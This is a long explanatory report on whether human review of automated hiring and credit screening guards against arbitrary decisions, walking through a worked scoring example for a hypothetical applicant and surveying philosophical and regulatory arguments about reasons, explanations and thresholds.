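# Human Review of Algorithmic Screening as a Safeguard Against Arbitrary Decisions

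## How automated screening works and where people review it

Automated screening uses a model's score or label to decide who advances, who is rejected, and whose file someone reads first. Employers use it to sort job applications, universities to sort candidates for admission, lenders to decide who gets credit, and public agencies to decide whose benefit claims to investigate. Critics often object that the results are arbitrary, meaning roughly that no adequate reasons support them. Organisations often answer that a person reviews the software's output. How well this answers the objection depends mainly on which cases the person reviews and what they can change, which the term "human review" does not specify.

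Automated screening is common in hiring but far from universal. SHRM (2026), the American professional association for human resources staff, found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting, a higher share than in any other branch of personnel work. House (2026) reports in *The State of AI in HR in 2026* that the research drew on more than 1,900 HR professionals. The share of those organisations using AI to screen applicants can be no higher than 27%, since SHRM also counts writing job advertisements and scheduling interviews as recruiting uses. But employers who filter applications with simple hand-written rules may not think of themselves as using AI. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reported a survey in which 70% of employers expected to use more AI and automation in recruitment over the next five years (*Here's what jobseekers need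 to know about automated recruitment decisions*, 2026). Automation appeals to employers because it lets them handle large numbers of applications consistently and quickly, according to the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026).

### From past records to a score

Some screening software only applies rules that people wrote beforehand, such as a minimum qualification. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes this from two uses of machine learning. A model can learn to imitate people's past judgements, such as the grades teachers gave essays, or it can learn to predict an outcome the organisation cares about.

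An employer that wants to predict an outcome might have files on the people it hired in earlier years. Each file lists the person's years of experience, entry test result and the length of any employment gap. Each of these items is called a feature. The files cover only people the employer hired, so nobody knows how the applicants it rejected would have done.

The employer next has to choose a target, the outcome that the model will predict, such as a good appraisal after the first year. Traditionally, people making such rules argue about which criteria should count and how much. With a predictive model, as the chapter explains, they argue mostly about the target, and the data then determine how much each criterion counts. The problem is that organisations tend to pick a target for which they already have data.

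Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs, and since 2023 a model has given them a list of suggested candidates for each vacancy. According to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), Jobindex trained the model on how candidates respond when recruiters contact them, and does not know whether those candidates go on to get the job. Over the 27 months studied, recruiters contacted about 1.35 million candidates, of whom 14.86% responded positively, 13.67% negatively and the rest not at all. A high score from such a model probably reflects whether a candidate will welcome being contacted more than whether she will do the work well.

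Training a model means finding its feature weights, the numbers by which it multiplies each feature. For a logistic model, a standard and fairly simple kind, the usual method calculates a penalty for each past hire, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. For a hire who turned out well, the penalty is 0.11 if the model had put the probability of that at 0.9, and 2.30 if it had put it at 0.1. A computer adjusts the weights to make the total penalty as small as it can. People can influence the result by penalising one kind of error more than the other, or by adding a penalty for large weights, which is called regularisation. The target and the penalties together make up the model's objective.

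The features also need a common scale, so the employer standardises them: it subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. If past hires averaged six years of experience with a standard deviation of three, nine years becomes 1.0. Suppose that training on these standardised features then gives:

score = 0.5 × experience + 0.8 × test result − 0.6 × employment gap

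probability of a good appraisal = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Someone who is average on everything scores 0 and has a 0.5 probability of a good appraisal. A test result one standard deviation higher adds 0.8 to the score, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. An employment gap one standard deviation longer cuts the odds by about 45%.

Applicant A has more experience than average (1.0), a somewhat better test result (0.6) and a long employment gap (1.5). Her score is 0.50 + 0.48 − 0.90 = 0.08, and her probability is about 0.52.

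Most scores are harder to trace. The Jobindex model takes the text of a job advertisement and a CV together and produces a single matching score. It has no separate number for employment gaps that a recruiter could look up and question.

### From the score to the letter

The employer needs a threshold to turn a probability into a decision. The threshold is the minimum probability at which applicants advance, and training does not supply it. This employer advances applicants with a probability of at least 0.6, so its software rejects Applicant A.

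Other organisations rank people instead and read from the top. Jobindex's model recommends the highest-scoring CVs for each vacancy, and recruiters may work through that list, skip it, or run their own searches. On average, they view about 106 of the 180,000 CVs per job and contact 23 people, though most of the CVs are irrelevant to any given vacancy. Ranking below the point where the recruiter stops reading has much the same effect on a candidate as scoring below a threshold, even if no one has set a cutoff.

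A human reviewer then sees the software's output on a case and can change the result. A decision by the reviewer that differs from the software's recommendation is called an override. After the decision, the applicant either receives a notice or hears nothing.

People can step in at every stage of this process, but they are different people.

| Step | Who can intervene | How |
|---|---|---|
| Past data | Model owner | Chooses which records and features to use |
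| Target | Model owner, with the employer | Decides what counts as a good outcome |
| Training | Model owner | Sets error costs and regularisation |
| Score | Applicant, reviewer | Correct a wrong entry, if they can see it |
| Threshold | Model owner, or the employer if it has the setting | Moves the cut-off |
| Ranked list | Reviewer | Reads further down, or searches outside the list |
| Human look | Reviewer | Considers facts that the features leave out |
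| Decision | Reviewer | Overrides the recommendation or follows it |
| Notice | Employer, then applicant | Gives a reason; contests it |

The model owner is whoever can change the model, often a vendor. A recruiter can override the result for Applicant A, but the weight of −0.6 on employment gaps still applies to the next person. The model owner could change that weight for all applicants but may never see an individual file. An applicant can correct her facts and object to the outcome if someone tells her what the facts and the outcome were.

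In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical employer that divides these powers further. Its software transcribes recorded interviews and gives each applicant a fit score from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score. The hiring manager gets a warning when a transcript looks unreliable and can ignore the score and assess the applicant herself. She can report the transcription fault but cannot fix it herself. A technician monitors statistics for whole groups of applicants and can switch the software off. A compliance officer judges whether the problems colleagues report amount to unfairness, and can also stop the software and propose a remedy. When they wrote out this division, Gaube and colleagues saw that two overseers might each leave a problem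 to the other.

### In, on and over the loop

People usually describe the reviewer as a human in the loop, on the loop or over the loop, but they use these terms so loosely that two organisations can mean different arrangements by the same term.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision is made without her contribution, she is in the loop and works as a gate. If decisions are made anyway but she can stop or alter them, she is on the loop and works as a switch. For example, a recruiter is in the loop if Applicant A's rejection waits until she clicks "confirm", and on the loop if the rejection letter goes out at midnight unless she steps in.

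The test deliberately requires little of the reviewer, so a recruiter who confirms two hundred rejections without reading them still counts as a gate. Baum and Laux accept this, but add that a person in the right causal position also needs the information, ability and authority to use it effectively. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the European Union's data protection authority, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that when operators accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even if a person gives the final approval.

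The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines define human-in-the-loop as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", as quoted in *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* by the law firm Kramer Levin. Under that definition, a recruiter who could open any file counts as in the loop even if she opens none. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) is stricter. Under its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, a person must take an affirmative action before any decision takes effect, and the software should give that person enough information to decide, such as the factors behind a recommendation and their weighting.

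"Over the loop" is the least settled phrase. The PDPC treats it as another name for "on the loop", meaning a supervisor who takes over when something goes wrong. DPEX Network's *‘Human-in-the-Loop’ Is Not a Magic Wand* reserves it for governance of the system as a whole. That narrower sense is more useful because it names a job that people in or on the loop don't do. Before any case arrives, a person over the loop sets the target, the threshold and the rule for which files need a human reader. Baum and Laux describe a similar role, which they call anticipatory involvement, but count it as a form of being on the loop. The PDPC's example of Suade Labs, a firm that makes software for financial regulation, shows why the distinction is useful. Suade keeps human experts in the loop to interpret individual results, while people over the loop decide whether the model should lean towards false alarms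 or missed cases, according to each user's preferences.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues for dropping the loop metaphor altogether. The metaphor suits the remote control of machines, where an operator receives sensor readings and sends back instructions, but in a hiring decision nothing is sent back. Worse, the paper argues, the phrase reassures people without specifying who is involved, what that person can see or whether their intervention has any effect. This criticism of the label seems right, but it doesn't undermine the gate-or-switch test, which concerns what causes a decision and doesn't depend on the metaphor.

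### Which files a person opens

An employer decides where in the process people review cases and how many they review. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 150 reach the threshold.

If the recruiter reviews every case, she can identify both the people the model overrated and those it underrated. At five minutes a file, that takes her about 83 hours, which is much of the labour the employer bought the software to avoid.

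She could review only the rejections, as a lender does when it gives refused applications a second reading. She would have 850 files to read and could reverse the rejection in any of them.

The reviewer needs only twelve and a half hours to review the shortlist, but every file she opens belongs to somebody who passed the software's screening. She can reject a person whom the model overrated. However careful, well trained and sceptical she is, she cannot reverse a rejection, because she never sees the files of the people whom the software turned away.

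In review on appeal, the software decides first, and a person opens the file only if the applicant complains. Large online platforms work this way when they remove content. According to an article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025), EU rules require qualified staff only after an initial decision, which may be fully automated. The number of files staff review depends on how many people know they can object. This limits review in hiring, since the ICO concluded from its focus groups that jobseekers do not always know how employers use AI and automation.

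The phrase "human in the loop" is most misleading when a person reviews only a shortlist. Baum and Laux note that whether someone is in the loop depends on the decision; a car may brake by itself but require the driver to confirm every lane change. By the same reasoning, a recruiter who reads only the shortlist is in the loop for invitations but not for rejections. Her employer can truthfully claim that no one is hired without a human decision, even though the applicants left off the shortlist were rejected without one.

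National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools* reports that the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) talked to more than 30 employers over a year and found automation most often in the early filtering of candidates. *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*, from the technology-law society SCL, reports the ICO's key finding that many employers with automated recruitment probably rely on some decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The ICO talked to too few employers to show how widespread this is.

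Applicant A is one of the 850. If the employer reviews only the shortlist, no one reads her file before the rejection goes out. If she asks why, the employer could truthfully say that her probability was 0.52 and needed to be 0.60. It could also say that her employment gap took 0.90 off a score that would otherwise have been 0.98, or that the model estimates that people with records like hers earn a good appraisal only about half the time. It is not obvious which of these, if any, is a reason for rejecting her.

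## Arguments about arbitrary decisions and owed reasons

The employer can give Applicant A a true account of her score, but her rejection may still be arbitrary, depending on what "arbitrary" means. If it is, whether she has a complaint depends on what employers owe the people they turn down. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about both questions. Their disagreement matters for human review because a reviewer who has to give reasons needs different powers from one who only has to catch mistakes.

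### What would make a rejection arbitrary

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2022) consider the possible meanings of "arbitrary" one at a time. They conclude that an employer does not wrong an applicant merely by rejecting her arbitrarily, even if the hiring manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces.

"Arbitrary" can mean unpredictable. Everyone has an interest in predictable hiring, because people plan badly when employers decide on grounds they never announced. Creel and Hellman doubt that this interest amounts to a general right. If an advertisement lists the qualifications for a job, and someone applies for it instead of another job because she has them, she may be entitled to expect the employer to stick to the list. That entitlement comes from the advertisement, which works rather like a promise, so an employer who announced no qualifications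 hasn't broken one.

"Arbitrary" can also mean unconstrained by rules. Software that gives Applicant A a score of 0.52 every time the employer runs it is hard to call arbitrary in this sense. Creel and Hellman reject the objection that a rule nobody can understand is as bad as no rule. They argue that people want explanations for other purposes. An explanation can expose a prohibited ground such as race, show a refused borrower what to work on, or let her point out that she never filed for bankruptcy. In their view, none of these purposes establishes a right to a comprehensible rule.

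The most plausible meaning of "arbitrary" is "unreasonable." But a reason can be good for the public, for the applicant or for the employer. If employers had a duty to act for the good of the public or the applicant, an employer that failed to do so would breach that duty, and calling its decision arbitrary would add nothing. Creel and Hellman therefore judge reasons by the employer's own aims. On their account, a hiring tool is arbitrary if it serves those aims worse than another tool the employer could have adopted.

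By that standard, Applicant A's rejection might not be arbitrary even if she is an excellent worker. Every tool makes mistakes, and one mistake doesn't show that a better tool was available. To show that her rejection was arbitrary, she would have to show that the employer had good evidence that its software was bad at picking workers overall. Even then, she would be making the odd complaint that the employer owes it to *her* to pursue its own interests efficiently. Creel and Hellman see no reason to think anyone has such a duty.

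They respond similarly to the principle that like cases deserve like treatment. If it means that an employer should apply its rule consistently, software does this. If it means that the rule should treat equally good workers equally, it amounts to the complaint they have just rejected, that the rule should be better at finding good workers. On their account, racial discrimination still wrongs people, but not because it is arbitrary, since using race would be wrong even when it correlates with something an employer is looking for.

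The argument covers employers and lenders who are free to choose their own criteria, but it doesn't easily extend to public agencies. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that governments often have a legal duty to base their rules on good reasons, because a person turned down by a benefits office can't apply to a different one.

The same chapter also disputes the conclusion for private employers. Hardly anyone would tolerate an employer who chose staff by tossing a coin, even if the losers could apply elsewhere, because it shows a lack of respect for people with a lot at stake. Creel and Hellman can reply that people often treat lotteries as a model of fairness, and that an employer who draws lots because it thinks this is fairest has a reason. The coin toss seems objectionable because it is careless, rather than because it relies on chance. Creel and Hellman accept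 that anyone whose actions affect other people should take those people's interests into account. It is hard to see how an employer does that if it never considers whether its grounds for rejecting applicants make sense. Creel and Hellman seem correct that applicants have no general right to an efficient employer, but employers could still have a duty to take some care.

### Rejection by every employer at once

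The objection to arbitrary screening is stronger when many employers use the same tool. Creel and Hellman cite a 2021 report that more than a third of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies, used one screening vendor, HireVue. Using different vendors may not help if they train their models on similar data, because the models can learn the same accidental patterns. If the few Williams College graduates in a dataset happened to be terrible employees, several models might learn to give lower scores to everyone who went there.

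Suppose ten employers each use a tool that wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants. If the tools make their mistakes independently, about six qualified applicants in a million are rejected by all ten. If all ten employers run the same tool on the same files, that number rises to 300,000 in a million, even though each employer's error rate is still 30%.

Creel and Hellman argue that excluding someone from nearly every employer needs a justification, whether or not the screening tool is arbitrary. A person excluded this widely loses much of her freedom to shape her life, and they think quite different moral theories would object to that. There is no justification when the tool is arbitrary. An accurate tool at least helps employers achieve their aims, though this may not be enough to justify a great harm. Checking whether a tool treats men and women or different races equally wouldn't reveal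 the problem, because a tool can pass and still misjudge the same individuals every time.

This leaves it unclear who owes the justification. If no employer does wrong by using a poor tool, it is odd to say that ten of them together do. Creel and Hellman propose that the state break up dominant vendors and that software choose at random among equally good models. These remedies suggest that responsibility lies largely with whoever can vary the tools. A recruiter at one company can't normally see that nine others have rejected the same person.

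### What a reviewer adds to a second opinion

Creel and Hellman's brief comments on human review weaken the case for it. In their view, a person who rechecks a random selection of results is a second classification method, and an organisation could add a second method without employing a person.

This argument seems correct if the purpose of review is to reduce errors. The employer should then ask whether the reviewer corrects more mistakes than she introduces, and whether another model would do the same at lower cost. The argument even gives recruiters' quirks some value, because ten recruiters with different prejudices are less likely to all shut out the same person than ten copies of one model, provided the recruiters sometimes depart from the model's recommendations.

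Human review can serve purposes other than reducing errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish several roles that a person in an automated process might fill, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, protecting the dignity of the people affected, and being someone to hold accountable. The first two roles can require different skills. A recruiter who judges candidates accurately may be unable to explain her judgments, while another may explain every decision clearly and be no more accurate than the software.

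Some corrections depend on understanding what a rule is for. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a system that assessed whether ill people qualified for a state-funded caregiver. One question was whether the person had any foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for someone whose foot had been amputated. A second model working from the same form would have repeated the mistake, but anyone who knew the question's purpose could have seen that the answer was absurd.

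Defenders of the second-classifier view can say that this only shows the need for a better form. A language model can also read a letter from Applicant A explaining her employment gap and write a relevant reply, so the ability to take in unexpected facts doesn't set a human reviewer apart. But a human reviewer can add a commitment. If she tells Applicant A that two years spent nursing a parent make no difference, she takes a position on everyone with a similar gap, and the applicant or a colleague can hold her to it. A second score of 0.55 doesn't commit anyone to a position, and neither does a language model's letter unless someone at the company takes responsibility for it.

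### Duties to consider the applicant

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision‑subjects*, explain why people might be entitled to this commitment. They begin with how people decide rather than what they disclose. A judge who settles bail by tossing a coin wrongs the defendant, even if she tells him about the coin, because she has not given him due consideration. Due consideration means using a procedure that responds properly to his moral claims on how she decides.

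Part of this duty concerns evidence. A court that knowingly used random numbers to predict reoffending, when it had an accurate method available, would wrong the people it detained. But accuracy on average isn't enough. Grant and colleagues imagine a defendant with a long criminal record whose neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused his past behaviour and that surgeons have since removed it. A risk score that doesn't take this testimony into account will rate him as dangerous. The judge would treat him unfairly if she followed the score, however well it works for everybody else.

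Decision-makers must also ignore some evidence, such as race in hiring. This is why Grant and colleagues object to "black box" models, which they define as highly flexible models that use many features and whose rules nobody can readily discover. Removing race or sex from the data may not be enough, because a model can often infer it from other features. Amazon abandoned a hiring model after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Creel and Hellman's position looks weaker here, because they value explanations as a way to expose prohibited grounds, and an explanation can do this reliably only if somebody can find out what rule the model follows.

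The obvious reply is that people are black boxes too. Psychologists have found that people often don't know why they decided as they did, and recruiters may discriminate without noticing. Grant and colleagues largely accept this. They answer that organisations have a third option, a simple model whose weights anyone can read, and that such models often predict about as well as complex ones and better than experts. This is a good argument for simple models, but not for having a recruiter second-guess them. On evidence, Applicant A's three-feature model already does much of what they want, though it can't take account of why she was out of work.

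*When is automated decision making legitimate?* answers the black-box charge differently. Employers, lenders and universities rarely leave important decisions to one person's private judgement, because individuals are biased and hard to read. They add written criteria, records, colleagues and appeals. They also demand reasons from people without expecting an accurate report of their thoughts, a point the chapter credits to the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg. Software that replaces the whole procedure should therefore meet the procedure's standards, not those of one unsupervised recruiter. This comparison is too generous to bureaucracies, as the chapter partly admits, since they can be as capricious as individuals and more dehumanising. It also implies that employers who add a lone reviewer, with no written criteria and no one to answer to, are restoring the weakest part of the old procedure.

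Grant and colleagues also argue that people sometimes owe each other consideration that no machine can provide. They imagine software that perfectly predicts how any juror would decide, using the same rules of inference and judgement as the juror. Once the lawyers have chosen a jury, the jurors go home and the software delivers the verdict. Something seems wrong with this, even though the jury would have reached the same verdict. They think the problem is that no member of the defendant's community has thought about his claims and taken responsibility for punishing him.

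The example may get its force from criminal punishment and the legal right to a jury. Grant and colleagues deny that the law explains all of it, and their other examples include financial advisers and people making medical decisions for an unconscious partner. But those people act on someone else's behalf, and a recruiter doesn't act on behalf of applicants. The argument seems weaker for the first sift of 1,000 applications than for a verdict. Where people do owe this kind of consideration, adding a human reviewer isn't enough to provide it. A reviewer who defers to the software without thinking makes no difference, while one who studies the file can give full consideration even after seeing the software's recommendation. Grant and colleagues decline to say much about the cases in between.

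### Whether applicants have a right to an explanation

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from what people need to look after themselves inside large institutions, which she calls informed self-advocacy. It includes being able to have some say in the rules, adjust one's behaviour to them, and challenge mistakes. Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of these because no one will tell him the charge or the rules of the court.

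To establish that this interest supports a right, Vredenburgh has to show that the interest is weighty and under threat, that explanations protect it better than the alternatives, and that providing them isn't too burdensome. She argues that people need two kinds of explanation. A causal explanation describes what generally leads to the outcome the rules reward, so that people can work towards that outcome. A normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for it, so that they can dispute the rule.

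A list of weights is neither of these. The 0.90 that Applicant A lost for her employment gap reflects a correlation among past hires, and it doesn't follow that a shorter gap would have made her better at the job. She also can't learn from it why gaps should count. If the employer said that skills in this field go out of date quickly, she could reply that she had kept hers up.

Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. All the applications involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh doubts that most people in Behm's position would have known what to do with the word "red". She makes the same point about employers who use credit scores to judge whether applicants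 are trustworthy. An applicant who learns that her credit score counted against her still can't object effectively unless she knows what the employer thought it showed.

Cost is the main difficulty. An explanation simple enough to understand may be too crude to be useful, and tailoring explanations to each person would be very expensive. Vredenburgh replies that organisations need only give the general rule, and that people should have free expert help in using it. An Australian welfare system assumed that people earned their annual income evenly through the year, and accused people of being overpaid on that basis. Once campaigners publicised this assumption, people with seasonal work could see what had gone wrong without an individual explanation. Her model for expert help is the caseworker who could tell a claimant which signature was missing from a form. Giving every rejected job applicant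 similar help would be a large undertaking.

Vredenburgh is neutral about how far the right to an explanation extends in the labour market, and regards a single job application as less serious than a single credit decision. She also thinks personalised explanations matter less when organisations use a variety of criteria. Although she starts from very different premises, she reaches a conclusion similar to Creel and Hellman's, that a rejected applicant has a stronger claim as more employers rely on the same tool.

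### Whether there is a reason to be found

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that the explanations people want exist. One way to explain a decision is to identify a factor without which it would have gone the other way. It is an open question whether anyone can reliably do this for complex models, and often it isn't enough. A refused borrower who learns that her short loan history made the difference may still wonder whether the lender sees it as a sign of inexperience with credit or as a convenient proxy for not being rich. She is asking for the reason behind the factor. Software has no reasons, so in Taylor's view it is a mistake to expect them from it.

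She adds that taking the demand seriously would mean scrutinising organisations far more closely than anyone scrutinised bank managers. She proposes judging automated decisions mainly by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object without knowing how it works.

The first of these doubts doesn't apply to simple models. Applicant A would have had a probability of 0.73 and advanced if her employment gap had been average, so the gap made a difference. But she would also have advanced with a test result half a standard deviation higher, so "because of your employment gap" is only one of several true answers. The doubt is more serious for a text-matching model like Jobindex's.

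Applicants who want reasons can ask the employer instead of the software. Taylor objects that companies often keep their reasons secret, but secrecy is a choice, and she agrees that asking would make sense if a company became more open. The harder problem is that the employer may have nothing to disclose. Someone chose to include employment gaps as a feature, but no one at Applicant A's employer need have decided that gaps should count, because the weight given to them came from the training data. The employer can truthfully say that gaps predicted poor appraisals. That is a reason for using the model, but it is much less clear that Applicant A can answer it, since nothing she says about herself will change the correlation.

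Looking at outcomes may be the only way to detect some kinds of unfairness, but it can't replace giving an individual an answer. Even if an audit showed that the software rejects most people with long gaps, Applicant A would be no closer to getting anyone to consider hers. Taylor herself says it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect people's control over their own lives.

### The value of choosing one's colleagues

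Some philosophers defend human involvement without claiming that it improves decisions. Bhargava and Assadi (2023), in *Hiring, Algorithms, and Choice*, accept that interviewers are poor at predicting performance and that algorithms already do better in some fields. They say this would undermine the case for interviews if prediction were their only purpose. But they argue that interviews also let people choose whom they work with, and that this choice has value in itself, however good algorithms become.

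This seems true, but it doesn't help Applicant A much. The value goes mainly to the people who choose, and someone who chooses colleagues for the pleasure of their company may reject other applicants for no reason those applicants could answer. It also applies most naturally to interviews, which come after the software has removed most of the applicants.

In *AI Recruitment Algorithms and the Dehumanization Problem* (2021), the philosophers Megan Fritts and Frank Cabrera argue that employers have a relationship with applicants as well as employees, and that replacing recruiters with algorithms can damage that relationship by substituting artificial values for human ones. An employer could reply that many applicants would gladly give up human contact for a better chance of fair treatment, and that recruiters' values include a preference for people who resemble them. This reply is strong when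 the relationship consists of an online form and a rejection letter, but weaker when a recruiter would have talked to the applicant.

### A test for reason-giving review

None of these arguments shows that every rejected applicant has a right to a human decision. But employers who say that human review makes their decisions less arbitrary are usually claiming more than a lower error rate, and the arguments suggest how to check that claim. The following test is this report's own. Human review restores reason-giving in a particular case if:

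1. the reviewer can state considerations relevant to the purpose of the decision;
2. those considerations made a difference to the result;
3. the applicant can answer them, and a good answer can change the result.

A decision can pass the test and still be mistaken. Passing also doesn't settle whether the employer has wronged anyone; ten employers, for example, could each pass while rejecting the same person. A reviewer can agree with the software's rejection and still pass, provided she would have reversed it if the facts had been different.

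Suppose a recruiter confirms Applicant A's rejection in a few seconds and writes that her skills are probably out of date. That reason is relevant to the job, and Applicant A could answer it. But the recruiter would have clicked "confirm" even if the file had shown a course completed last month, so that reason did not affect the decision and the review fails. Now suppose the recruiter asks about the gap, finds that a licence needed for the job has expired, and rejects Applicant A for that reason. If the recruiter then moves her to the next stage after she sends proof that she has renewed it, the review passes.

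The second condition is the hardest to check. A recruiter may sincerely but mistakenly believe that she would have decided differently, so asking her won't settle it. An employer can learn more by giving reviewers pairs of files that differ only in the consideration the reviewers cite, or only in the score the software displays.

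## What disputing weights and objectives involves

Applicant A's answer can change the result only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and who that is depends on what she disputes. She might say that the software has her employment record wrong, that it counts gaps too heavily, that the employer has set the bar too high, or that the model predicts the wrong thing. A recruiter can usually settle only the complaint about the record. The other complaints concern the model or its settings, and acting on them changes results for other applicants too.

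### Four disputes over one rejection

Applicant A's score is 0.08. She needs about 0.41 to reach the employer's threshold, a probability of 0.6.

Suppose the employment gaps of past hires averaged six months, with a standard deviation of twelve. Applicant A's figure of 1.5 then means two years out of work. But she spent one of those years on a temporary contract, which the software missed on her CV. Her true figure is 0.5, so the deduction falls from 0.90 to 0.30. Her score rises to 0.68 and her probability to about 0.66, and she advances. A reviewer can settle this by checking a payslip and correcting the entry, provided Applicant A finds out what the entry was. Nobody else's result changes unless the software misreads temporary contracts in general, in which case the vendor has to fix it.

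Applicant A might agree that she was out of work for two years but explain that she was nursing a parent. The entry is correct, so the reviewer can take her explanation into account only by overriding the result.

Applicant A might instead accept the entry and object to the weight. If the weight were −0.2 instead of −0.6, her deduction would again be 0.30, her score 0.68 and her probability about 0.66. Any weight closer to zero than about −0.38 would let her pass. The result for her is the same as if the reviewer had corrected her record, but the model owner would have to change the weight for everyone.

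A dispute over the threshold is really about the costs of two mistakes. The employer can interview someone who would not have earned a good appraisal, which is a false positive and costs c_FP. Or it can reject someone who would have earned one, which is a false negative and costs c_FN. If an applicant's probability is p, interviewing her has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and rejecting her has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Interviewing costs no more than rejecting when

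(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. A threshold of 0.6 fits the rule only if c_FP is 1.5 times c_FN, which means the employer treats a wasted interview as one and a half times as bad as turning away a good worker. If the employer treated the two mistakes as equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5 and Applicant A would advance.

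The employer may never have compared these losses, but working out their ratio gives Applicant A a basis for argument. The employer can fairly reply that an interview takes up staff time, while losing one good applicant does it little harm if plenty of others remain. The calculation leaves out the harm a wrongful rejection does to Applicant A unless somebody decides to include it.

The employer might also have chosen 0.6 simply because it could hold only 150 interviews. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) describes a method that adapts the threshold to limited resources. A threshold set this way doesn't reflect a judgment about costs. Applicant A can gain a place only if someone else loses one, so she would have to argue that she is a better prospect than the weakest person on the shortlist.

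The last dispute is over the target, a good appraisal, which is a manager's opinion. If managers marked people down for having taken time out, regardless of their work, the weight of −0.6 may reflect the managers' attitudes more than anyone's performance. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* warns that many models that seem to predict an objective outcome in fact reproduce human judgement. Some developers do this openly by training models to predict which applicants recruiters invited in the past.

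If the employer trained a model on past invitations and the weight on gaps came out at −1.0, with the other weights unchanged, Applicant A would score −0.52, with a probability of 0.37. If it instead trained the model on work samples, marked by assessors who knew nothing about anyone's history, and the weight came out at −0.1, she would score 0.83, with a probability of 0.70. These weights are invented, and in practice the other weights would change too. No one can work out the real weights from the existing model. The employer would have to collect data on the new outcome, perhaps for years, and train the model again.

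| What she disputes | Change | Score | Probability | Who can make the change | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Gap entry from 1.5 to 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.66 | Reviewer | Nobody, unless the error recurs |
| Weight | −0.6 to −0.2 | 0.68 | 0.66 | Model owner | Potentially every applicant |
| Threshold | 0.6 to 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.52 | Employer, or model owner | Everyone between 0.5 and 0.6 |
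| Target | Appraisals to blind-marked work | 0.83 (invented) | 0.70 | Employer and model owner together | Potentially every applicant |

Sometimes a complaint about the target is really a complaint about the employer's goal. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* discusses an American healthcare system that used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted patients' costs, and it underestimated how much Black patients would benefit because they had lower costs than equally ill patients who weren't Black. The chapter points out that the system's managers may have wanted to reduce costs, in which case the target suited their goal and the goal was the problem, although people usually describe the case as a poor choice of proxy for medical need. Similarly, an employer may want staff who never take time off. Applicant A's complaint is then about that goal, and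 a better target won't help her.

### Why a weight is not yet a reason

The dispute over the weight is harder than it looks, because a weight by itself doesn't show what the employer holds against anyone.

The size of the weight depends on the units. The −0.6 applies to each standard deviation, which here is twelve months. If the employer measured gaps in months, the weight would be −0.05, which looks trivial, but every applicant's score would stay the same. A reviewer who looks for the largest weights is therefore partly comparing units. It is more useful to compare how much each feature changes the score. Three years of experience add 0.5, or about 0.17 a year, so a recruiter can judge whether it is reasonable for one more year out of work to cancel about 3.6 years of experience.

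A feature's weight also depends on which other features the model includes. Suppose the employer records both the length of a gap and the number of months without a payslip, and the two standardised figures are always the same. Weights of −0.3 and −0.3 then give every applicant the same score as weights of −0.9 and +0.3. In the second version, months without a payslip seem to count in people's favour. A reviewer can't tell from the outcomes of past hires which version is right, since both make the same predictions.

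A feature can have a large weight even when it has no connection with the outcome. In an example from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), one measurement combines a signal with an unrelated disturbance, and another records the disturbance alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the weights are 1 and −1. In hiring, the first measurement might be a test result that combines ability with coaching, and the second a record of how much coaching each person had. Coaching would get a weight of −1 even if coached people were neither better nor worse at the job. Because this weight corrects the test result for coaching, a recruiter who mistook it for prejudice and had it removed would give coached applicants an advantage. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that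 this can happen even in the best possible classifier, so it isn't a sign of bad modelling.

Something similar could weaken Applicant A's case. If the software counts experience from the date of a person's first job, it counts her two years out of work as experience. Part of the weight on gaps would then only cancel the credit she received for those years. At 0.17 a year, that credit would account for a little over a quarter of the 0.6.

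An employment gap may also be a proxy for something else, such as dismissal, illness or caring for a relative. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a hypothetical coach who picks runners by the colour of their shoes. The only shop sells small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and runners with bigger feet happen to be faster, so the method works until the shop changes its stock. If most gaps among past hires followed a dismissal for poor work, the weight given to gaps could go wrong in the same way once a recession puts good workers out of a job.

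In some models, features also interact. A model might deduct a lot for an employment gap if the applicant has little experience, but deduct nothing if she has a great deal. Such a model has no single weight on gaps to dispute.

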